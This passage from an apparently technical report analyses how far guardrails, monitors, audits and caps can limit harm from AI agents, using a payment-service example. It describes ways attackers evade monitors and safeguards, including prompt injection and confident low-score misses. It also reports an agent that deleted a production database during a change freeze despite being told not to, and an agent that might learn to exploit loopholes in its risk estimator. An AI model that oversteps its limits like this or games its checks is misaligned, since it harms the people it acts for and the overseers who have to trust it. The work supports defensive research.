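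If there are few distinct inputs, the operator can set an upper limit on each one's harm rate by counting how often it caused harm. For example, the agent that accepts only requests from a fixed menu has 1,000 items that each come up about 10,000 times a month. If an item caused no harm in a month, the zero-failure rule puts its harm rate below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. But dozens of the 1,000 limits might be too low by chance. For all 1,000 to hold at once with 95 percent confidence, the operator can allow each a 1 in 20,000 chance of being wrong, which raises the limit to about 0.1 percent. These limits still assume that each item stays as risky as it was, so they don't cover the hijacked accounts.

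When inputs are free text, nearly every input is new and has no past outcomes to count. The operator then needs an assumption that connects the inputs already checked to new ones. Certified calibration assumes that the attacker can change an input only slightly. Conformal certificates assume that new violations resemble a labelled collection of old ones. Bayesian bounds assume that one theory on a list is true. Of the three methods, only Bayesian bounds limit the harm probability of each input separately.

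### Limits on how far a score can move

A calibration attack alters an input to change a model's confidence without changing its predicted label, so someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice it. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) found that such attacks on image classifiers need few queries and that existing defences leave significant gaps. These attacks matter for a harm estimator because the label usually changes at a score of 0.5, while the service may block actions at a far lower score. Lowering a score from 0.3 to 0.00001 would then turn a block into a pass while the label stayed "harmless".

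In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised one image classifier's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 percent with tiny changes to the pixels. The error of a classifier trained to resist attacks on its labels rose less, from 9.0 to 13.5 percent. They then worked out how bad calibration could get under such an attack.

Their method starts from a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the outputs. Two images that differ only slightly produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averages must be close. For each image $n$, this gives a radius within which the label can't change, and limits $l_n$ and $u_n$ on the confidence after any change within that radius.

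The worst case for the Brier score follows directly. This score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. An attacker who can't change the labels does most damage by lowering confidence in the right answers and raising it in the wrong ones, so the maximum is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{n\ \text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{n\ \text{wrong}} u_n^2\Bigr].$$

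Suppose a classifier labels one image correctly with confidence 0.9 and another wrongly with confidence 0.6. An attacker can lower the first confidence as far as 0.7 and raise the second as far as 0.8. The Brier score is 0.185 before the attack and at most 0.365 after it.

The calibration error is harder to bound because it depends on which predictions share a bin. An overconfident wrong answer can cancel an underconfident right one in the same bin, and an attacker can raise the error by moving them into different bins. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination of confidences and bins. They call the result approximate because the search may stop short of the true maximum, so the value it finds isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

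The certified errors grow quickly with the radius. On a standard set of small images, at a radius of 0.05, models that were certifiably right on about 85 percent of images had a worst-case calibration error of about 11 percent. At a radius of 1, the best models were certifiably right on fewer than 40 percent of images, and the worst-case error was 56 percent. Training on calibration attacks reduced that error to 47 percent.

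Even a tight certificate of this kind wouldn't address group B. It limits how much worse the scores on a fixed set of test inputs can become, so it doesn't cover an attacker who sends different inputs. It also doesn't show that the original scores were right. If a harmful request already scores 0.00001, the attacker doesn't need to alter it, and the certificate only shows that very similar requests also score low.

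A small numerical radius also suits images much better than text. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel changes by an invisible amount, so all images within the radius should get the same label. But deleting one word can reverse an instruction such as "do not pay this invoice", while someone can completely rewrite a fraudulent email without changing what it asks for. A radius measured in edits would have to be very large to cover the rewritten email. It would then also cover harmless emails, and a certificate that required the same score for both would be useless.

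### Certificates from labelled violations

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives a conformal certificate, which doesn't need a distance between inputs, for agents that call tools. A judge scores each proposed action, and a gate blocks those at or above a threshold. The operator collects actions known to violate a policy and sets the threshold so that the gate would miss few of them. If an episode has at most $H$ steps and the miss rate per step is at most $\delta/H$, its chance of being unsafe is at most $\delta$.

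The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled violations and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. It doesn't require the judge to be accurate or its scores to be calibrated. If the judge is poor, the threshold is very low.

Exchangeability also sets a limit on how strict the target can be. Suppose the operator has $n$ labelled violations and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. The gate misses the next violation only if it scores lower than all $n$. By exchangeability, each of the $n+1$ violations is equally likely to have the lowest score, so

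$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

For a target below $1/(n+1)$, the data can't support any threshold that lets something through, and the gate has to block everything.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations, repeatedly using half of the data to set the threshold and the other half to test it. That leaves 17 or 18 violations for setting the threshold, so the lowest target they can support is between 5.3 and 5.6 percent. At a target of 5 percent, every judge blocked everything. At 10 percent, one of the better judges missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions.

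A target of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 labelled violations. At 100 a month, the payment service would take about 83 years to collect them. If each episode had 20 steps and the target applied to the whole episode, the target per step would be 1 in 2 million and the service would need about 2 million violations. Ray notes that an operator can avoid this twentyfold increase by calibrating on whole labelled episodes. The 52 real dangerous actions that Anthropic collected for Claude Code could support a target no lower than about 1.9 percent.

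The service may not need such a strict target, however. The miss rate is a share of all violations, while the 1 in 100,000 in the running example is a share of the actions that pass. If 1 in 1,000 proposed actions is a violation and the gate misses 1 percent of violations, about 1 in 100,000 proposed actions is a violation that gets through. A target of 1 percent needs only 99 labelled violations. But the certificate holds on average over possible collections of violations, so the miss rate with a particular collection may be higher. With 99 violations, there is a 5 percent chance that the true miss rate is above about 3 percent.

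The larger problem for a defender is that the certificate assumes exchangeability. Like a threshold from Learn Then Test, it holds only if new violations are distributed like the labelled ones, and an attacker breaks that condition by repeatedly sending one kind of violation that scores near zero.

Blocking can break exchangeability even without an attacker, because a blocked agent may try something else. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a strict gate. In 34 tasks a planted attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. Ray takes these five as evidence that the gate's decisions changed what the agent did next. In a larger run, the strict gate cut the attack success rate from 4.7 to 0.4 percent, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25 to 18 percent.

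### Adding a budget for the attacker

Ray extends the certificate to an attacker who can alter what the judge reads, within a budget $\rho$. The budget might be a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker can insert into a tool's output. He knows the judge's scoring function and threshold and can adapt at every step. But the proposed action, its effect and whether it violates the policy all stay the same. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most $\bar\eta$ at any threshold, then

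$$P(\text{unsafe episode}) \le \delta + H\bar\eta.$$

The operator can restore the original guarantee by aiming for a miss rate of $\delta/H - \bar\eta$ per step. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, $\delta$ is 5 percent and $\bar\eta$ is 0.2 percentage points. The target per step falls from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, and the minimum number of labelled violations rises from 199 to 333. If $\bar\eta$ were 0.5 points or more, the target would be zero or negative.

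Measured effects are far larger than that. At a threshold of 0.5, adding one fixed 16-token text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Since $\bar\eta$ has to cover every threshold and every change within the budget, it would be at least that large for these judges, which rules out any strict target. Ray concludes more cautiously that a test at one threshold reveals a weakness but can't establish whether the correction would work. The correction needs an upper bound, and the measured increase is only a lower bound, like a red team's success rate.

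Adversarially robust conformal prediction handles the same budget more directly by building it into the scores before setting the threshold. Emde and colleagues mention earlier work that applies conformal prediction to certified models in this way. For each labelled violation, the operator computes the lowest score the attacker could produce within the budget, then sets the threshold at the smallest of these scores. A new violation can't score below its own worst case, which falls below the threshold with probability at most $1/(n+1)$. The miss rate therefore stays within the original limit, even under attack.

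The drawback is a lower threshold. If the lowest-scoring violation scores 0.30 and an attacker could push it down to 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.05, and the service also blocks every harmless action that scores between 0.05 and 0.30. With text, the operator also has to prove how far rewriting can lower a score, which is as hard as choosing a radius for certified calibration.

Neither version stops an attacker who picks a different kind of violation. A budget limits how much he can disguise a given action, but he can switch from fraudulent invoices to leaked passwords without disguising anything. The new violation is not exchangeable with the old ones, even when the budget is zero.

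### The most pessimistic theory that is still plausible

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive upper bounds on the probability of harm that hold for every input at once. They compare the approach to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The average of the members' harm estimates can be wrong if the correct member is in the minority, but the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest estimate.

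The method weights each theory $\tau$ by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability, set before seeing any data, times the probability that the theory assigns to the data $D$. Each theory also assigns a harm probability $h_\tau(x)$ to each input $x$. The true theory is $\tau^*$.

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the theories form a countable list on which no two are equivalent, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The true theory's posterior then tends to 1, so after some number of observations it stays the most probable theory. For each input, the guardrail picks the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. By that choice,

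$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}(x) \le P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x).$$

Once the true theory is the most probable, $P(\tilde\tau \mid D)$ can't exceed $P(\tau^* \mid D)$, so $h_{\tau^*}(x) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x)$. This bound holds from the same moment for every input, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among inputs. But the operator can't tell from this result when that moment has come.

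Attack traffic is also far from independent, since an adaptive attacker bases each attempt on the last. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use the weaker fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, however long the sequence. They compare this to a stock whose price isn't expected to rise. If the stock had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times today's price, buying it now and selling at that price would be profitable on average.

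One limit follows from this fact directly. The true harm probability is at most the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's prior. This limit is often above 100 percent. A stronger version ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory stays in this set $I^\alpha$ at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, and then

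$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} h_\tau(x)$$

for every input at every time.

Suppose the payment service has three theories about requests to forward long email threads. Under the first, which has a posterior of 90 percent, the requests are harmless. Under the second, which is true but has a posterior of only 9 percent, they have a 1 percent chance of leaking a password. Under the third, which has a posterior of 1 percent, that chance is 50 percent.

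| Rule | Estimated chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.59% |
| Highest among kept theories, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0% |
| Highest among kept theories, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 1% |
| Highest among kept theories, $\alpha = 0.004$ | 50% |
| Theory with the largest product | 50% |

The average is below the true chance of 1 percent, so a safeguard that used it with a threshold of 0.8 percent would let these requests through. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the limit is exactly right, but only by luck. If the true theory had a prior of 10 percent and the operator wanted 95 percent confidence, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.005, and the guaranteed limit would be 50 percent. The weaker limit would be 0.005/0.005, or 100 percent.

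A realistic list would have far more than three theories, and the true one might have a prior of one in a million. To keep 95 percent confidence, $\alpha$ would then have to be below 1 in 20 million. Almost any action might look dangerous under some theory that passes such a low threshold. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations of harmless behaviour could help limit it.

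In principle, these limits cover the hijacked accounts, which no bound based on density ratios covered. A theory can describe the attackers as well as the inputs, including how often hijackers send ordinary-looking requests. But if 1 percent of ordinary-looking payments are now fraudulent under one plausible theory, the limit for all such payments is at least 1 percent. The service would then be right to worry about these payments but still couldn't tell which ones to block.

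The data may also fail to distinguish the true theory from a dangerous rival. One theory might predict when fraud happens and another when someone records fraud. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the set, so the guardrail can use the higher of their two harm estimates. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. Once the records are wrong, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory. A payment service's records are already wrong if its customers report only one fraud in ten.

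### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a small simulated problem. An agent chooses among ten actions, each described by ten features that are present or absent. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, and every reward includes random noise. The agent learns about the list from its rewards and prefers actions that it expects to have high rewards. If a single reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which they call a death. Otherwise an episode lasts up to 25 steps. High reward and harm therefore go together, as they might for an agent that pursues profit.

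Before each step, a guardrail removed the actions whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold $C$. If no actions remained, the episode ended. One guardrail used the average over all theories, two used the cautious rules for independent and dependent data, and one used the true theory, which would be unknown in practice. Each ran for 10,000 episodes at several thresholds.

With the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died at low thresholds but died often at $C = 0.1$. Even with exact probabilities, an agent that takes a 10 percent risk of death 25 times has a 93 percent chance of dying. With the averaging guardrail, the agent never died at low thresholds, but at higher ones it died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

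Results for the dependent-data rule varied greatly with $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. It rejected few actions when $\alpha$ was near 1, and the agent died often. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ early deaths began to reduce it. At middling values of $\alpha$, the rule did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The independent-data rule was about as cautious as the dependent-data rule with a small $\alpha$, even though the data here weren't independent.

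In a separate check with a large $\alpha$, the dependent-data rule's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so an operator who checked only that rate would have missed the rule's failure on the actions that mattered most, much as a pooled calibration error hides confident misses.

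The theory guarantees little at such settings. The simulation has 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, so the guarantee with 95 percent confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theory gives no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.001.

### A theorem about dangerous predictors

In the simulation, a computer could calculate the posterior exactly. For an agent that reads email, a neural network would have to approximate it, and the network might not be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) addresses one version of this worry, that training could produce a network whose errors add up to a harmful plan.

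They consider a predictor trained to match the Bayesian posterior on a fixed dataset. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. They define a predictor as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, using it raises the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. The theorem is

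$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, they group randomly initialised predictors by training loss and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous at any level of loss, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

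The proof takes only a few lines if we assume $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to underestimate the danger in 100 conversational turns with each user. If each of these 10,000 mistakes had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that training has no reason to favour dangerous predictors if it never rewards consequences. In practice, no one can compute either number directly. Red-teamers could refute a claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but they couldn't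 confirm it.

The argument from coordination doesn't apply to an attacker looking for harmful actions that the guardrail confidently scores as low-harm. A fraudster needs only one isolated mistake, a payment whose harm the guardrail underestimates, and he can exploit it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and prompt injection from the theorem, along with honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They expect some protection from a dataset that records untrusted text as a source's claim, so that the predictor doesn't treat it as an instruction, but they leave this to future work.

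They also claim that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident where the true posterior isn't. "Rarely" refers to the distribution of queries in use. They acknowledge that some unusual queries may still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training. An attacker who chooses queries after training ends can make those queries common.

### When a network estimates the limit

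The same problem affects the Bayesian limits on single inputs. Let $u(x)$ be the true limit and $\hat u(x)$ the network's estimate of it. If the estimate is never more than $\varepsilon$ too low, any mix of inputs that passes a threshold $t$ has a harm rate below $t + \varepsilon$. But testing measures only the average error, and an average shortfall of 0.00001 could come entirely from one thousandth of the traffic. Those inputs would form a new group B, and an attacker could send only them, even though the bound was meant to make such groups harmless.

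The errors may also favour the attacker. The guardrail has to find the most pessimistic plausible theory for each action while the agent waits. If the search misses that theory, the estimated upper bound on harm can only be too low. A network that underestimates a theory's posterior can drop the theory from the set of plausible ones, with the same result. Bengio and colleagues write that finding this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

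They leave open how to correct for these errors conservatively, and note that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent trained to complete tasks behind such a guardrail might learn to do this without an outside attacker, because the guardrail lets through actions whose risk it underestimates.

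The methods for limiting score changes and miss rates could reduce these errors, but each still relies on its own assumption. Smoothing the network would keep its estimate steady under small changes to the input, but rewritten text could still change it. An operator could also lower the threshold until the network missed few labelled violations, but this would guarantee a low miss rate only on average, over violations like those.

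An operator could avoid the approximation by using a model small enough to calculate exactly, as in the simulation. For payments, the model might use only the amount, the age of the supplier's account and whether the bank details have changed. The limits would then be exact for the theories on the list, but a short list of simple theories is less likely to include the true one. If a language model has to extract those facts from an email, an attacker can try to deceive the language model instead.

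## Safeguards that do not rely on the score alone

An operator who can't prove an upper limit on each action's risk has to expect some harmful actions to get confidently low scores. The operator therefore needs ways to find those actions that don't depend on the score, and limits on the harm they can do when nobody finds them.

### Random audits of passed actions

Suppose the payment service inspects a random 1 in 1,000 of the actions it lets through. If an attacker repeats a harmful action 1,000 times, the chance that staff inspect at least one of them is

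$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If an attacker acts only once, the chance that an audit catches him is 0.1 percent. Audits therefore work best against someone who finds a harmful action that gets a confidently low score and repeats it, and they do almost nothing against a single large theft. Because audits are random, knowing the estimator's scores doesn't help an attacker avoid them.

With 10 million passed actions, the service has to pay for 10,000 reviews a month. At $1 each, that comes to $10,000, or a tenth of a cent per action. The price of $1 is an assumption from Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a study of agents that make tiny automatic payments. Their median payment was $0.007, so even this light audit would use up a seventh of it. Reviewing every payment that their detectors flagged cost more than seven times the value of all the payments checked, and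 reviews became affordable only when the median payment was above about 5 cents. They conclude that for such small sums, staff should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, and not each payment. (Both work for Gordon AI, which makes the detectors they tested.)

Random audits are also the only source of unbiased labels for low-scoring actions, because customers report only the harm they notice and red teams label only the attacks they thought of. But audits give a very noisy estimate of how many harmful actions pass. A month's sample of 10,000 actions usually contains no harmful ones, and each one found represents about 1,000 that passed.

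If staff find no harmful actions in a month of reviews, the zero-failure rule lets them conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3,000 passed. To show that fewer than 100 passed, they would need to review about 300,000 actions and find none harmful. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that any valid audit needs at least that many reviews, up to a constant factor.

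To deter large thefts, the operator can assign half of the same 10,000 reviews to a random sample of the 50,000 largest payments, which gives each of those payments a 10 percent chance of inspection. The estimates stay unbiased if the operator weights each theft found by the inverse of its chance of inspection. But the chance of catching someone who makes 1,000 small payments falls from 63 to about 40 percent, so attackers have a reason to switch to small payments.

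All this assumes that reviewers recognise harm. If they recognise only half of it, auditing 1 action in 1,000 is no better than auditing 1 in 2,000, and the operator will estimate half the true harm. The hijacked accounts are a worse problem, because a reviewer who reads only what the estimator received can't tell a hijacker's request from the customer's without phoning the customer. An attacker who makes his requests look ordinary gets past the audit too, and the reviewers' false labels make the service look safer than it is.

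### Watching for changes in the traffic

Because audits find so few cases, operators also look for signs of an attack that need no labels. The number of blocked actions is a poor sign, since attacks that the estimator misses don't add to it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train small models called probes to read a safety classifier's internal state and estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29 and 81 percent of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. Probes given only the classifier's score caught fewer in every comparison, because the score of a confident miss carries little information about the mistake.

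The probes' estimates also feed an alarm that goes off after a sustained rise in suspicious verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu tested it on one classifier by adding ten unfamiliar categories of content to ordinary traffic, one at a time, and steadily raising each category's share from zero to 30 percent. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but by then the new category typically made up 11.5 percent of traffic, and about 420 of its items would have arrived on this schedule. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic. A simpler monitor, which only compared the distribution of scores with the usual one, also detected the new category in every run. It did so slightly later, at 13.4 percent of traffic, but had no false alarms in the 90 clean runs.

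These delays are far too long for the payment service. The 1,000 hijacked requests that raised its harm rate elevenfold are 0.01 percent of a month's traffic. A monitor with more data might detect smaller changes, but the estimator receives the same information for hijacked requests as for ordinary ones, so its internal state doesn't change either.

After an alarm, someone has to label new data to repair the probes. This took a median of 600 labels and brought the probes back to within 5 percentage points of their earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases. Each repair also added the new category to what the monitor treated as normal traffic. When several campaigns followed one another, two of the later ones raised no alarm. The campaigns followed a fixed schedule, and no attacker adapted to the monitor. A real attacker could keep the volume low, or raise it so slowly that the operator came to accept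 it as normal.

### Hiding the score and limiting attempts

A calibrated score helps an honest operator decide which cases are worth a person's attention. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compares each message's phishing score with the scores of known legitimate messages and computes what share of them score at least as high. If the share is above 10 percent, the message goes through without review. Between 1 and 10 percent, it goes to an analyst, and between 0.5 and 1 percent, to a specialist. Below 0.5 percent, the system blocks it automatically, and staff can undo the block. About nine in ten legitimate messages therefore go through without review, but so does a phishing message with a confidently low score.

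Yaldiz and colleagues warn that calibrated scores could also help an attacker find the regions where a model is most vulnerable. Extreme scores would tell the attacker less, but they would leave the operator little room to set a threshold or decide which cases to escalate. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest using the calibrated score internally and not showing it to users, though they concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

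An attacker can infer something about a message's score from how the service behaves. In a system with several levels of review, a message that goes through at once must have scored low, and an analyst has probably reviewed one that goes through an hour later. The operator could hide the difference by delaying every message, but this would also delay honest senders. Withholding the reasons for a block also hurts honest agents, which can use those reasons to correct their plans.

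Some attacks also need no feedback. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) studies language models that classify articles, and planted text that makes them give the attacker's chosen answer. A gate rejects answers in which the model has too little confidence. One kind of planted text was written without querying the models, and 99 to 100 percent of the hijacked answers it produced passed the gate. These answers tended to have lower confidence than honest ones, but not low enough to fall below a threshold that rarely rejects honest answers.

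Limits on attempts do not stop an attack that works early. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate a simulated control room. It caps the length of each attack session but describes the caps as "not security guarantees". Almost all successful attacks came within the first three turns.

Such limits are more useful when an attacker has to search for a harmful input that gets a confidently low score. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of his harmful inputs does, and the service closes an account after ten blocked attempts. He will need about 100 accounts to find one. At $40 an account, the search costs $4,000. That would deter someone who hopes to steal $500, but not someone who can reuse the input a hundred times.

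Linking accounts makes the fraudster's search harder. If his accounts all try to pay the same bank account, the operator can count their attempts together, and ten attempts in total give him only a 1 percent chance of finding a miss. Linking also makes audits more useful, because staff who catch one miss can then find every other account in the group. However, it can harm honest customers who share a device or a payee, such as employees of one firm, who may lose access because of what a colleague did. The fraudster can also get around linking by using separate bank accounts or, if the service uses a detector that anyone can download, by finding a confident miss on his own computer before he uses the service.

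### Estimators that miss the same attacks

A second estimator may catch attacks that the first one misses, but it helps less if the two tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose each misses 1 percent of attacks. If their misses were independent, only 0.01 percent of attacks would get past both, and an attacker who tries new inputs at random would need about 10,000 attempts. If half of the attacks that the first one misses also get past the second, 0.5 percent get past both, and the attacker needs about 200 attempts.

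Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that receive the same input:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the separate miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation for layer $i$. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if $\rho$ is zero, and in the example $\rho$ is about 0.49.

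Real estimators can be about this strongly correlated. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested several safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have got past both judges. Instead 5.2 percent did, about half of what either missed alone. Using models from different companies helped little. Pairing one of these judges with a fixed set of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, and the pair missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent that independence predicts.

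A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it would add to the other layers. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, the layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught no more of the harmful actions that a group of three judges had missed. Miss rates also depend on what happens to the cases a layer refers to a human. One judge missed 1.4 percent of the harmful actions if referrals counted as catches, and 9.8 percent if they didn't. An operator without enough reviewers will probably have a miss rate closer to the second figure.

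The good result for rules has serious limitations. Developers had tuned or corrected the rules on two of the three sets of test actions. On the third, the rules missed 52.9 percent. Yang also did not test adaptive attackers, and notes that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Against such an attacker, combining the rules with the judge would work only as well as the judge alone.

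Alotaibi and Ahmed tested attackers who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around a small open model, including a probe that distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93. The probe stopped none of the attacks, because the attacker had moved the probe's score into the range of harmless prompts. A guard model cut the attack success rate from 74 to 3 percent, but a different attacker with a thirtieth of the first one's search budget succeeded 19 percent of the time against the same guard.

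They also checked whether measurements of single layers predict how the whole stack performs. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded than predicted. The false-refusal rate was also higher than predicted, at 83 percent instead of 60 percent. An operator therefore has to test the assembled stack, both on attacks aimed at that stack and on harmless traffic. The problem may grow as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

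### Limits that hold whatever the score

If every estimator misses an attack, the loss depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the payment service lets each account spend at most $200 a day. Someone who hijacks 1,000 accounts can steal at most $200,000 a day, even if every fraudulent payment scores 0.00001. To steal more, they would have to hijack more accounts or continue for longer, which gives the operator more time to notice. Honest customers with larger invoices will need an exception, and attackers will look for accounts that have one.

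The spending cap has to apply to the running total rather than to each payment. In Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, detectors flagged 90 percent of sessions with payments over the limit, but only 53 percent of those in which the agent split a payment to stay under it, and none of those in which it rotated between payees. A cap on the running total limits losses from both tricks even when detectors miss them. It still allows smaller losses. Genuine sellers who overcharged by 15 to 70 percent stayed within the limits, and the detectors flagged only 3 percent of these cases, compared with 6.5 percent of clean sessions flagged by mistake.

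An operator can cap violations as well as money. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) analyses a control program that counts every action that breaks a fixed rule and halts the agent when the count reaches $B$. If at most $m$ actions can take place between two checks, the number of such violations never exceeds

$$B + m - 1.$$

With a budget of 3 and a check after every fifth action, an agent can commit at most seven violations before it has to stop. This limit holds for every attacker and any length of run, because the proof doesn't depend on any model's output. The violation count never goes down, so waiting doesn't help an attacker. But an honest agent that makes three mistakes also has to stop, and the guarantee covers only violations that the rules can recognise. For other violations, the paper gives only probabilistic bounds.

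Any of these caps can also fail because of a programming error. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a system with proved spending limits whose developers found a defect in their own enforcement, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper recommends asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. It also describes an agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch the database, but nothing in the software enforced it.

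Fixed permissions remove abilities that a task doesn't need. An agent that can't forward email outside the company can't leak a password through a group B request, however low the request scores. But many customers need to forward email outside the company. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a classifier that reads each task and grants permissions to match. Weighted by severity, 34 percent of the unneeded access it still granted came from the permission to read databases, which covers both harmless and sensitive records. The paper proposes splitting that permission by how sensitive the data is. Even precise permissions don't prevent some attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists misuse within the permitted scope, attacks on the details of an action, and attacks spread over several sessions. For example, an agent with permission to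 pay suppliers can still send the correct amount to the wrong bank account.

A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running the agent's programs, also works without any estimate of harm. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of agent testing by the company's red team. The exploitable agents usually had the same weaknesses: too many people could use the agent, it could run arbitrary code, it could connect freely to outside networks, or it could read passwords and keys. Model judges tended to approve commands that programmers use every day, even when an attacker had made those commands run malicious code. Blocking outside connections slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to work through the agent, but they could still sometimes get credentials out through the chat. NVIDIA recommends fixed controls as the first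 line of defence and lists its own product, OpenShell, among the suitable sandboxes. Its commercial interest doesn't undermine the finding about outside connections, but the post gives no attack success rates with and without each control.

Organisations that don't sell sandboxes give similar advice. On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance on adopting AI agents. According to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026), the guidance recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and requiring human approval for irreversible operations such as financial transactions. TechInformed reports that under the guidance, operators should also refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. Technology Policy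 Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found much the same requests in public submissions to NIST, including fixed policy rules, minimal permissions, and monitoring with a way to undo actions. This agreement shows what practitioners consider sensible, but doesn't measure how much harm the controls prevent.

Random audits are much more valuable when actions can be undone. An audit normally finds a theft after the money has gone. Suppose the payment service holds each payment to a new payee for a day and does its audits within that day. If a fraudster sends 1,000 such payments at once, staff have a 63 percent chance of inspecting at least one while they can still cancel them all. However, the hold also delays customers who have urgent bills, and the fraudster may switch to payees the account has paid before.

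Reversible payments also make a different fraud possible. Srivastava and Paul's data come from a payment system without reversals, but they expect that where payments can be reversed, the cheapest attack will be for a customer to claim falsely that the agent paid without permission. The operator could disprove this only with a record of what the customer had authorised, and Srivastava and Paul write that nothing keeps such a record today.
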